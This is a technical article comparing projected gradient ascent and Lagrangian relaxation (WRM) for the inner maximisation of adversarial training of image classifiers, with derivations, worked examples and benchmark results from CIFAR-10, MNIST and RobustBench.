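# Projected gradient ascent and Lagrangian relaxation for the inner maximisation in adversarial training

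## The maximisation inside adversarial training

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, resistant to small input changes chosen to cause mistakes. The trainer alters each training example in the way that most increases the model's loss, then fits the model to the altered version. Every training step therefore includes a search for the worst change. Projected gradient ascent searches within a set of fixed size and moves the change back into the set whenever a step takes it outside. Lagrangian relaxation allows changes of any size but subtracts a penalty from the loss being maximised, and the penalty grows with the size of the change.

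### From ordinary training to the min–max objective

A classifier is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights, written θ. For an image x it returns a score for each possible class. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly those scores fit the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small:

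minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of L(θ, x, y)

The trainer does this by gradient descent, computing the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, moving the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeating with the next batch of images.

A low average loss on ordinary images gives little protection against images altered to raise the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It labelled 95.2% of the test images correctly, but only 3.5% after an attack that changed each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack used the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels. It kept the weights fixed and changed the image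 to increase the loss, whereas training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights to reduce it.

Mądry and colleagues put the adversary into the training objective itself:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation added to the image, ‖δ‖ is its size, and the radius ε is the largest size the adversary may use. The bracket holds the inner maximisation, and the minimisation over weights around it is the outer problem. Min–max objectives of this kind are much older than deep learning (the same authors trace them to the statistician Abraham Wald). They are attractive because a small maximum in the bracket means that no allowed perturbation causes a large loss, even one from an attack nobody has invented yet. However, a search may stop short of the true maximum, and the smaller value it finds does not give this guarantee.

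### Norms, radii and threat models

The size of a perturbation δ depends on the norm used to measure it. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so δ is a list of 3,072 numbers. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value in that list, and the L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squares.

Software usually rescales colour values to run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 8 steps out of 255 is written as ε = 8/255. Under L∞, this lets the adversary move every colour value in the image at once by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. The common L2 radius on the same images is 0.5, which lets the adversary move a single colour value halfway across its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over 2 steps each. Moving all the values by 8 steps gives an L2 length of about 1.74, so neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other.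 Under either norm, x + δ must also remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

A threat model is the set of perturbations the adversary is assumed to be able to make. Researchers pick a radius small enough that the correct label should stay the same throughout the set. If the radius is too large, the task becomes meaningless. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey. But a small radius captures only part of what people mean by robustness. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) calls resistance to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and lists rotations, colour shifts and other perturbations that such norms describe badly.

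Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish white-box attacks, where the adversary can read the model's weights and gradients, from black-box attacks, where the adversary sees little beyond the model's answers to queries. Adversarial training is white-box because the trainer has access to the model's weights and gradients.

### Two forms of the inner problem

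Write d(x, x + δ) for the distance between the original and the altered image. The inner problem then comes in a constrained form and a penalised form:

Constrained: maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

Penalised: maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · d(x, x + δ) over δ

In the constrained form, the user chooses ε, the maximum distance the adversary may move an image, and distances up to ε carry no penalty. In the penalised form, the user chooses the multiplier λ, which is how much extra loss the adversary must gain to justify one more unit of distance. The search then determines the distance, which can differ from image to image.

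A simplified case makes the difference concrete. Suppose that near some image the loss rises in a straight line, by g for each unit of distance r. Under the constraint the adversary goes all the way to r = ε whatever the value of g. Under a penalty on squared distance the adversary maximises g·r − λr², which peaks at r = g/(2λ), so an image on which the loss climbs twice as steeply gets a perturbation twice as long. (With a penalty on plain distance, this straight-line loss would give all or nothing: no movement if g is below λ, and movement as far as the pixel limits allow if g is above it.)

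Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, developed the penalised form for adversarial training, typically with squared distance as the cost function and with γ as the multiplier. They acknowledge that they give up requiring a prescribed amount of robustness in exchange for an inner problem they can solve under stated conditions.

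### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

Suppose the search has found a worst perturbation δ*. The trainer then needs the derivative of the bracketed term with respect to the weights θ. A result that John Danskin published in the 1960s resolves the apparent difficulty that δ* itself depends on θ.

The theorem has three conditions. The set of allowed perturbations must be compact, which for lists of numbers means closed and bounded. The loss must be differentiable in θ for every δ in that set. And the derivative must vary continuously with θ and δ together. The maximum then has a slope in every direction h, and that slope equals the largest value of h · ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y) over all the maximisers δ*, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. If there is only one maximiser, this reduces to a simple rule:

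the gradient of the maximum = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y), with δ* held fixed

The trainer can find δ*, treat the altered image as an ordinary training example, and take the usual weight gradient there without differentiating through the search. This works because, at a maximum, a small permitted shift in δ gains nothing to first order, so the change in δ* as the weights change drops out of the gradient. The same holds for the penalised form, because the term λ · d(x, x + δ) does not contain the weights.

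When several perturbations maximise the loss, a gradient step computed at one of them can increase the worst-case loss. Cevher (2023) gives an example in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. Let the model have a single weight θ and loss θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. The maximum is |θ|, which is smallest at θ = 0, where every δ ties for the maximum. A trainer who picks δ = 1 there gets a gradient of 1, moves θ below zero, and increases the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues claim, in a corollary in their appendix, that any one maximiser gives a direction of descent if its gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false.

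Real networks also fail to meet the other conditions. Many use the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so is not differentiable at zero, and the search finds at best an approximate maximiser. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems but found in their experiments that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training. Cevher likewise remarks that the missing guarantee of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

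### Why the search is hard

A deep network passes its input through many nonlinear layers, so the loss is not a concave function of the input and has many separate peaks. If it were concave, gradient ascent from any starting point would lead to the maximum. Instead, the search stops at whichever peak it reaches, and the gradient there does not indicate whether a higher one exists elsewhere in the allowed set.

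Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. A practical search therefore returns a lower bound on the true maximum.

The search can still succeed in typical cases even though the problem is hard in the worst case, and each method has its own argument for why. The argument for projected gradient ascent is empirical. Mądry and colleagues found many peaks that were far apart but had very similar loss values, so it hardly mattered which one the search reached. Lagrangian relaxation has a mathematical justification. It subtracts a penalty on squared distance, weighted by λ, which curves the objective downwards. If the loss is smooth and λ is large enough, the objective becomes concave and has a single peak.

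### Counting the cost in passes

A forward pass runs an input through the network from first layer to last and computes the loss. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers to compute gradients with respect to the weights, the input or both. These passes account for nearly all the computation in training, so counting them gives a convenient, hardware-independent measure of computation.

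An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass per example. Each step of a gradient-based inner search adds another pair, so a training step with K search steps takes K + 1 pairs. Mądry and colleagues used 7 search steps on CIFAR-10, which makes 8 pairs, or about eight times the computation of ordinary training. Sinha and colleagues report that their method, which uses the penalised form, took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

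### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly, is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the threat model. Computing this exactly would require solving the inner problem exactly, so researchers run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might cause more errors. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At radius 8/255, its accuracy fell from 56.1% under a single-step attack to 50.0% under 7 steps and 45.8% under 20.

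Weak tests misled the field for years. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace part of the trouble to fixed step sizes and part to cross-entropy itself. When a model is almost certain of the right class, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

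- projected gradient ascent on the cross-entropy, with a step size that adjusts itself;
- the same search on a different loss, which does not change when the model's scores are rescaled;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. The accuracy it gives is still only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave two of the component attacks more iterations on small samples of images and found that the default limit often stops them too early.

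RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues fixed its radii at 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with a hundred classes), and at 4/255 for L∞ on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. They exclude models that have zero input gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation each time they classify, because such designs often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. A separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy any attack has achieved, which can differ from the AutoAttack result by enough to decide the ranking. In a copy of the CIFAR-10 L∞ table from April 2026, the leading model has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The second-placed model scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its design reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

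Most entries are well below that. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the average clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture.

| Test set and threat model | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
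| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points |

The last column is approximate because about half of the comparisons use a related architecture, not the same one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to about 14 points.

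Every row of the table has a fixed radius, so these scores measure success on the constrained problem. A model trained with a multiplier can be scored here only by testing it at a radius that its training did not specify.

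## Projected gradient ascent with a fixed radius

Projected gradient ascent works on the constrained form of the inner problem, with the same radius ε for every image. It repeatedly takes a short step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then moves the result back into the allowed set. Most papers call the method PGD, for projected gradient descent. Cevher calls this name incorrect, since the search goes up the loss.

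### The best short step

Close to any given image, the loss is nearly a straight-line function of the pixel values. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a small change v raises the loss by about

g · v = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₙvₙ

The best step of size α is the v that maximises this sum subject to ‖v‖ ≤ α. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) derive the search direction from this sum, and the direction depends on the norm.

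Under L∞, each pixel value may change by up to α whatever happens to the others, so each term of the sum has its own separate maximum. The term gᵢvᵢ is largest when vᵢ has size α and the same sign as gᵢ:

L∞ step: v = α · sign(g)

Under L2, the pixels share a single budget of length, and the sum is largest when v points exactly along the gradient:

L2 step: v = α · g / ‖g‖₂

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this second version as the "Fast Gradient L2" method. The L∞ step raises the approximated loss by α times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, and the L2 step raises it by α times the length of g.

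Neither formula uses the overall size of the gradient. Textbook projected gradient ascent adds α · g itself, so its steps shrink when the gradient is small. Cevher notes that practitioners prefer to repeat the sign step. Mądry and colleagues chose the sign step because it makes the step size simpler to set. A step of 0.01 moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient by 0.01.

### Moving back into the allowed set

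Projection replaces a point outside a set by the nearest point in it. For the two common norms this takes one line of arithmetic:

L∞ projection: replace every δᵢ above ε by ε, and every δᵢ below −ε by −ε

L2 projection: if ‖δ‖₂ is greater than ε, multiply δ by ε / ‖δ‖₂

Programmers call the first operation clipping. The second shortens the perturbation without turning it.

The altered image must also have valid pixel values. Under L∞ a second clip takes care of this exactly, because both limits apply to one pixel value at a time. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, combines them into one formula for images on the scale from 0 to 255, where x′ is the pixel value after the step:

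min { 255, x + ε, max { 0, x − ε, x′ } }

With ε = 8, a dark pixel at 3 may end up anywhere from 0 to 11. Under L2, rescaling and then clipping always gives a permitted image, since clipping can only bring a pixel value closer to its original. But the result is not always the nearest permitted image, so the two operations only approximate the projection.

### A worked example

Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.5, and the gradient stays at (3, −1) throughout the search. The radius is 0.1 and the step size is 0.04. The sign of the gradient is (1, −1), so each L∞ step adds 0.04 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.04 from the second.

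| Step | Image after the step | Image after clipping | Total rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.54, 0.46) | (0.54, 0.46) | 0.16 |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.58, 0.42) | 0.32 |
| 3 | (0.62, 0.38) | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.40 |

The third step overshoots the radius in both pixels, and clipping puts the image at a corner of the allowed square. A fourth step would overshoot again, and clipping would return the image to the same corner. Both pixels have moved by the full 0.1, although the loss is three times as sensitive to the first pixel.

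With the L2 norm, each step has length 0.04 and points along (3, −1), so it adds about (0.038, −0.013). After three steps the perturbation has length 0.12. Rescaling it to length 0.1 gives about (0.095, −0.032), and the image becomes about (0.595, 0.468). Now the first pixel moves three times as far as the second. The loss rises by only 0.32 because the L2 disc of radius 0.1 fits inside the L∞ square and leaves out its corners.

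The example also shows why the sign step is convenient. If the gradient were (0.003, −0.001), as it might be for a model nearly certain of the right answer, the sign steps would be unchanged, but adding 0.04 times the raw gradient would take 2,500 steps to reach the same corner.

### Random starts and step sizes

In a real network the gradient changes with the input, so the search recomputes it at every step, and the starting point can affect where the search ends. Mądry and colleagues start each search at a random point in the allowed set. One reason, according to *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter with code, is that always starting at the original image could produce a model whose loss is shallow at exactly those images but climbs steeply a short distance away, which would make the starting gradient a poor guide for the search.

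Mądry and colleagues argue that one start per image is enough during training, because the trainer goes through the data many times and each image gets a new start on each pass. During testing, however, an attacker needs only one success, so a careful tester restarts the search several times and counts the attack on an image as successful if any run changes the predicted label.

The steps must together be long enough to reach the edge of the set. A search that starts at the original image and takes 10 steps with α = ε/20 can get at most halfway there. Beyond that, the choice of step size is empirical. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 models with 20 search steps and varied the step size from ε down to ε/8. Steps of ε/2 or ε/4 gave the most robust models and ε/8 the least, even though 20 steps of ε/8 are enough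 to cross the whole set. When they fixed the step size at ε/6 and raised the number of steps from 10 to 40, robustness hardly changed.

### The full training loop

With K search steps per image, radius ε, search step size α and learning rate η for the weights, L∞ adversarial training runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of images x with their labels y.
2. For each image, draw every value of δ at random between −ε and ε, then clip x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
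3. Compute g, the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input. Replace δ by δ + α · sign(g), clip δ to the range from −ε to ε, and clip x + δ to the range from 0 to 1. Do this K times.
4. Hold δ fixed and compute the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the weights. Average it over the batch.
5. Subtract η times that average from θ, and return to the first step with a new batch.

Danskin's theorem would justify the weight update in step 4 if the search had found the true maximum. According to the tutorial chapter, it is common to also include some unaltered images in the loss, which tends to improve accuracy on unaltered images a little.

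The chapter applies a simple version of the loop to MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1 and 20 search steps of 0.01. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 1.1% of clean test images and 71% of attacked ones. After ten passes of adversarial training, the same architecture misclassified 0.9% of clean images and 2.8% of attacked ones. According to the chapter, the drop in clean error is specific to MNIST. Doubling the number of attack steps, making each step five times as large or adding a random start left the error under attack between 2.8% and 2.9%.

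### From one step to many

The loop developed from a method that needs much less computation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. If an adversary moves every input of a linear unit by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output changes by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of inputs. The change to each input stays at ε, but the change in the output grows with n. An image has thousands of inputs, so many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output.

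This account led them to the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which takes a single L∞ step of the full size ε from the original image:

δ = ε · sign(g)

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the formula gives the true worst perturbation, so no search is necessary. With labels y of 1 or −1, weights w and offset b, the worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b))), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. When such a classifier was trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

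The single step fooled deep networks even though they are not linear. At ε = 0.25, it made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test images. It was also fast enough to use during training, whereas an earlier team had generated its adversarial training examples with a slow constrained optimiser that made extensive experiments impractical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and on FGSM images, and the error on FGSM images fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left that error between 86% and 91%, so the direction of the perturbation mattered. However, they tested the network with the kind of attack it had trained on, and a better search might have raised the error much further.

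*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced a better search, the "basic iterative method", which repeats the sign step with a small step size and clips the result after each step. On the scale from 0 to 255, each step changed a pixel value by 1. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, slightly more than needed to reach the edge of the allowed set. This method is L∞ projected gradient ascent, except that it starts at the original image.

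More steps help because the linear approximation fails within the radius. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its output is exactly linear only within a single piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed where these pieces begin and end along the line from an image to its FGSM counterpart. The line crossed many pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction did. The gradient at the original image therefore describes only the beginning of the line.

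Mądry and colleagues measured what this does to training. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images at radius 8/255, and it then classified 95.1% of FGSM test images correctly, more than the 90.3% it managed on clean ones. Under multi-step projected gradient ascent it classified none. FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network had fitted those and little else. (Later work on single-step training found ways to delay or prevent this failure.)

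### The restart experiment

To test whether taking many steps instead of one brings the search near the maximum, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. They continued each run until the loss stopped rising, and did this for both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks.

The final losses for each image formed a narrow cluster with no extreme outliers. Adversarially trained networks had much lower final losses, which also clustered tightly. But the runs ended at different points. The distances between the final perturbations were close to the expected distance between two random points in the set, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two of these peaks, but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some peaks lay in directions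 that had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so a single gradient step from that image could not have reached them.

From this they conjectured that if gradient searches all end at about the same loss, a model trained against projected gradient ascent should resist every first-order adversary, meaning any attacker that uses only the loss and its gradients with respect to the input. They compared the idea to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it, even though unlimited computation could.

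### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues set ε = 0.3 and trained with 40 steps of 0.01. The radius is large because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. As Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out, people can still read the digits after changes of about that size. An ordinarily trained network scored 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM. The adversarially trained network held up much better:

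| Attack on the adversarially trained MNIST network | Random starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | – | 95.6% |
| Projected ascent, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| Projected ascent, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| Projected ascent, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| Projected ascent, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |
| Projected ascent, 100 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 20 | 95.7% |

The last row is a black-box attack, in which the adversary trains a similar network, attacks it, and hopes the same perturbations also fool the target network. This did much less damage than running the same search on the target network directly.

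On CIFAR-10, each step of the attack used in training changed a colour value by 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. The network was far less robust than the MNIST one, although the radius was about a tenth as large. A 20-step attack cut its accuracy to 45.8%, and a 30-step attack cut it to 46.8% using a different loss, which compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the others. Perturbations computed on a separately trained copy of the network left accuracy at 64.2%.

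Larger networks also did better. A CIFAR-10 network with narrower layers reached 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.7% under attack, about 8 and 2 points below the wide network. Very small MNIST networks could learn the ordinary task but learned nothing useful from strong adversarial examples. Fitting a whole neighbourhood around each image takes a more complicated decision boundary than fitting the image alone.

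The best CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench now exceed these results by more than 25 points of robust accuracy. But this defence appeared when researchers kept proposing defences that others soon broke, and stronger attacks lowered its robust accuracy by only a few points.

### The case for a fixed radius

People who favour the method do so mainly because ε has a meaning before training begins. Anyone can check whether an altered image stays within a radius of 8/255 without knowing anything about the model. The meaning of ε also stays the same when the model, loss function or training schedule changes, so two teams who choose the same norm and radius are working on the same problem.

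Every training example also respects the stated threat model. Projection comes after every step, so the trainer can stop the search at any point and have a permitted perturbation, although a poor search gives a weak one. When the tester later uses the same norm and radius, the model is tested on the kind of perturbation it was trained to resist.

Training with a fixed radius supports only a narrow claim of robustness, as its supporters acknowledge. The tutorial chapter calls it "not really relevant" to test an L∞-trained model against L2 attacks, because the model wasn't trained to resist them. To make a model resist several kinds of attack, the trainer should define them all in advance and train on each. The chapter concedes that the set people really care about, every image that looks reasonably the same to a human, is extremely hard to define.

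Cost is the remaining argument. Clipping a CIFAR-10 image takes a few thousand comparisons, and rescaling takes a few thousand multiplications and one square root. A forward and backward pass through a modern network takes many millions of operations. For norm balls, then, the projection adds almost nothing to the cost of the gradient that each step needs anyway. (Sets with more complicated shapes can lose this advantage.)

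### Do clustered losses show that the search works?

The restart experiment provides much of the evidence here, but it cannot prove that the search finds the global maximum. All 100,000 runs used the same kind of search, so they could only find peaks that a gradient search reaches from a random start. If a much higher peak attracted one start in a million, there would be about a 90% chance that all 100,000 starts missed it. Mądry and colleagues say that the experiment does not rule out isolated maxima with much larger values, and they repeat the point in the lecture notes.

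There is also some doubt about whether similar losses mean equally good searches. Wang and colleagues compared models that they had trained with different step sizes. The training examples had almost identical distributions of loss, yet the models differed in robustness. They proposed another measure, the largest further rise that the linear approximation predicts anywhere in the allowed set. For an L∞ ball it has a closed form:

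c = ε‖g‖₁ − δ · g

where g is the gradient at the current perturbation δ. In the two-pixel example, c starts at 0.40, falls to 0.24 and 0.08 after the first two steps, and reaches zero at the corner. Lower values of c went with more robust models where the loss had shown no difference. This is a better check on whether a run has finished climbing, but c is zero at a low peak as well as a high one, so it says nothing about the global maximum either.

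Wang and colleagues also found that a more thorough search is not always better for training. When they used FGSM for the first 20 of 120 passes through the data and projected gradient ascent afterwards, the final model was more robust than with projected gradient ascent throughout. The tutorial chapter advises that a strong attack inside the loop is the key to the method, but on this evidence the attack's strength matters mainly later in training.

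Even a perfect search for the highest loss could miss some errors. Cevher gives an example with four classes. One perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so the model misclassifies the input. Another gives the correct class 0.26 and every other class at most 0.25, so the model is still correct. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it is higher in the second case (about 1.35 against 0.71). A search that maximises it would choose the second perturbation, which causes no error. This problem comes from the loss function, so it would affect a penalised search just as much.

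Attackers also have to find any hidden peaks. If 100,000 restarts with full access to the model's gradients do not reach a peak, an attacker with similar tools probably will not either. The conjecture about first-order adversaries predicts that better gradient attacks will gain little, and later tests have mostly supported this. Cevher reports that a CIFAR-10 model trained with 10 search steps had 46.7% accuracy under a 10-step attack and 45.9% under 40 steps. Accuracy fell to 44.4% under AutoAttack's self-adjusting search and 43.6% under an attack that targets each wrong class in turn, which avoids the problem with cross-entropy. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports a similar drop for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, from 55% under a weaker attack to 52.5% under the strongest attack tested.

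Drops of two or three points in accuracy are large enough to change a ranking, but much smaller than the collapse to zero that followed FGSM training. The tutorial chapter also plots the loss around a test image along the gradient and along a random direction. The surface is steep for the ordinary network and nearly flat for the adversarially trained one, which suggests that training flattened the loss rather than just making the directions that increase it harder to find. The chapter includes the caveat that a steep direction could still exist outside the plot.

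The search can't prove that a network is robust, because it gives a lower bound on the worst loss and a proof needs an upper bound. One way to get an upper bound, described in the chapter, is to replace the network's exact behaviour with a looser convex description that covers everything the network could do. The network is then trained on the worst case of that description. The chapter still reports that training on the lower bound gives better clean accuracy, and better accuracy against the strongest attacks available, than training on the upper bound.

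## Lagrangian relaxation with a fixed multiplier

WRM, the training method of Sinha and colleagues, penalises the adversary for distance from the original image and keeps the penalty's multiplier fixed throughout training. They derived it from an adversary that has a single limit on perturbation across the whole data distribution and can perturb some images more than others. For a deep network, the worst case under such a limit is generally too hard to compute, so they solve the penalised problem instead.

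### An adversary with a shared budget

The function c(x′, x) is the cost of changing image x into image x′, typically the squared distance between them. Sinha and colleagues make the cost of changing a label infinite, so the adversary can alter only the image.

A transport plan specifies how much of the probability at each image in one distribution goes to each image in another. The Wasserstein distance between the data distribution P₀ and an altered distribution P is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

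W(P, P₀) = the minimum over transport plans of the average of c(x′, x)

The adversary may choose any distribution P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ, and picks the one with the highest average loss.

Suppose the data consist of two equally likely images, whose losses rise by 1 and 3 per unit of distance, and the mean squared distance can be at most ρ = 0.01. An adversary with a fixed radius of 0.1 moves both images by 0.1, which raises the average loss by 0.20. An adversary with a shared budget moves them by 0.045 and 0.134, which keeps the mean squared distance at 0.01 but raises the average loss by 0.224.

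Moving both images by 0.1 was also within the shared budget. In general, if no image moves farther than ε, the average squared distance cannot exceed ε². An adversary with a Wasserstein budget of ρ = ε² can therefore do at least as much damage as one with radius ε in the same norm.

### The duality result

Searching over all distributions looks hopeless, but a duality theorem turns it into a separate search for each image. Define the robust surrogate as the largest loss the adversary can reach after paying for distance:

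φ(θ, x, y) = the maximum over δ of [ L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · c(x + δ, x) ]

For continuous losses and costs, the theorem is then:

the worst average loss within budget ρ = the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of [ λρ + the average of φ(θ, x, y) ]

The average on the right is over the original data. In the two-image example, the minimum is at λ ≈ 11.2. At that value, λρ and the average rise in the surrogate are each about 0.112, which gives the same total of 0.224.

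The Lagrangian shows why the right-hand side is an upper bound, and *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) starts its proof by writing it out. For any distribution P within the budget, adding λ(ρ − W(P, P₀)) to the average loss cannot lower it, because ρ − W(P, P₀) is not negative. Letting the adversary maximise this sum over all distributions, including those outside the budget, cannot lower the maximum either. Without the budget, nothing links the images, so the adversary can solve each one separately, and the result is the average of φ plus λρ. The bound holds for every λ ≥ 0, including the one that makes it smallest.

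Equality is more surprising, since the loss can have many peaks as a function of the image. But the average loss is linear in the distribution P, and the Wasserstein distance is convex in it. Leaving the data alone costs nothing, so there is always a choice strictly inside the budget. Standard convex duality then gives equality. The proof must also exchange the maximum with the average, and *A Short and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) shows that this exchange is both necessary and sufficient for the duality to hold. (For a single image with a hard radius, the argument fails and there can be a duality gap.)

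Sinha and colleagues credit the theorem to Blanchet and Murthy and add their own proof for convex costs. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) states that the theorem holds for very general costs, even ones for which W is not a metric, and identifies λ as the Lagrange multiplier of the budget constraint.

### The algorithm

To use the theorem with a chosen ρ, a trainer would have to find the matching λ, which might be so small that nobody can compute the surrogate. Sinha and colleagues therefore fix λ and let the budget vary:

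minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of φ(θ, x, y)

With the cost ‖δ‖², where ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm, training runs as follows:

1. Take an image x with its label y, and set δ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input, subtract 2λδ, and move δ a short way in the resulting direction. Repeat until δ is close to the maximum.
3. Hold δ fixed, compute the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the weights, and take an ordinary training step.

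The loss gradient pushes the image away from its starting point, and the term 2λδ pulls it back, more strongly the farther it has gone. The two balance when

δ = ∇L(θ, x + δ, y) / (2λ)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input. As in the straight-line case, a steeper loss gives a longer perturbation, but the slope that counts is the one where the image ends up. The search needs no projection onto a ball of fixed radius, and its steps depend on the actual size of the gradient.

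After training, the trainer can average the cost of the final perturbations over the training set. This average, ρ̂, is the budget the adversary actually used. It depends on the model, the data and λ, so the trainer cannot know it in advance.

### When the inner problem has one peak

The method's main advantage rests on the smoothness of the loss. The loss is smooth with constant β if its input gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance:

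‖∇L(θ, x, y) − ∇L(θ, x′, y)‖ ≤ β‖x − x′‖

Where second derivatives exist, this keeps the curvature of the loss between −β and β in every direction. Subtracting a quadratic penalty lowers the curvature by the same amount everywhere. If that amount is more than β, the resulting curvature is negative in every direction and the objective is strongly concave, so it has a single local maximum, which is also the global maximum.

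The threshold depends on whether the cost includes a factor of one half:

| Cost | Curvature of λ times the cost | Strongly concave if |
|---|---|---|
| ½‖δ‖² | λ | λ > β |
| ‖δ‖² | 2λ | 2λ > β |

Sinha and colleagues state their theory for costs with curvature of at least 1, so λ > β is sufficient. Their experiments use ‖δ‖², for which λ only has to exceed β/2.

Suppose a single pixel has value 0.6, so δ can range from −0.6 to 0.4, and the loss changes by 0.1δ + 2δ². The second derivative of the loss is 4, so β = 4, and with cost δ² the threshold is λ = 2.

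With λ = 3, the adversary maximises 0.1δ − δ², whose only peak is at δ = 0.05. Gradient ascent from δ = 0 with a step size of 0.25 gives 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.04375, halving the distance to the peak each time. After ten steps the error is about 0.00005. Optimisation theorists call this linear convergence, meaning that each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the error.

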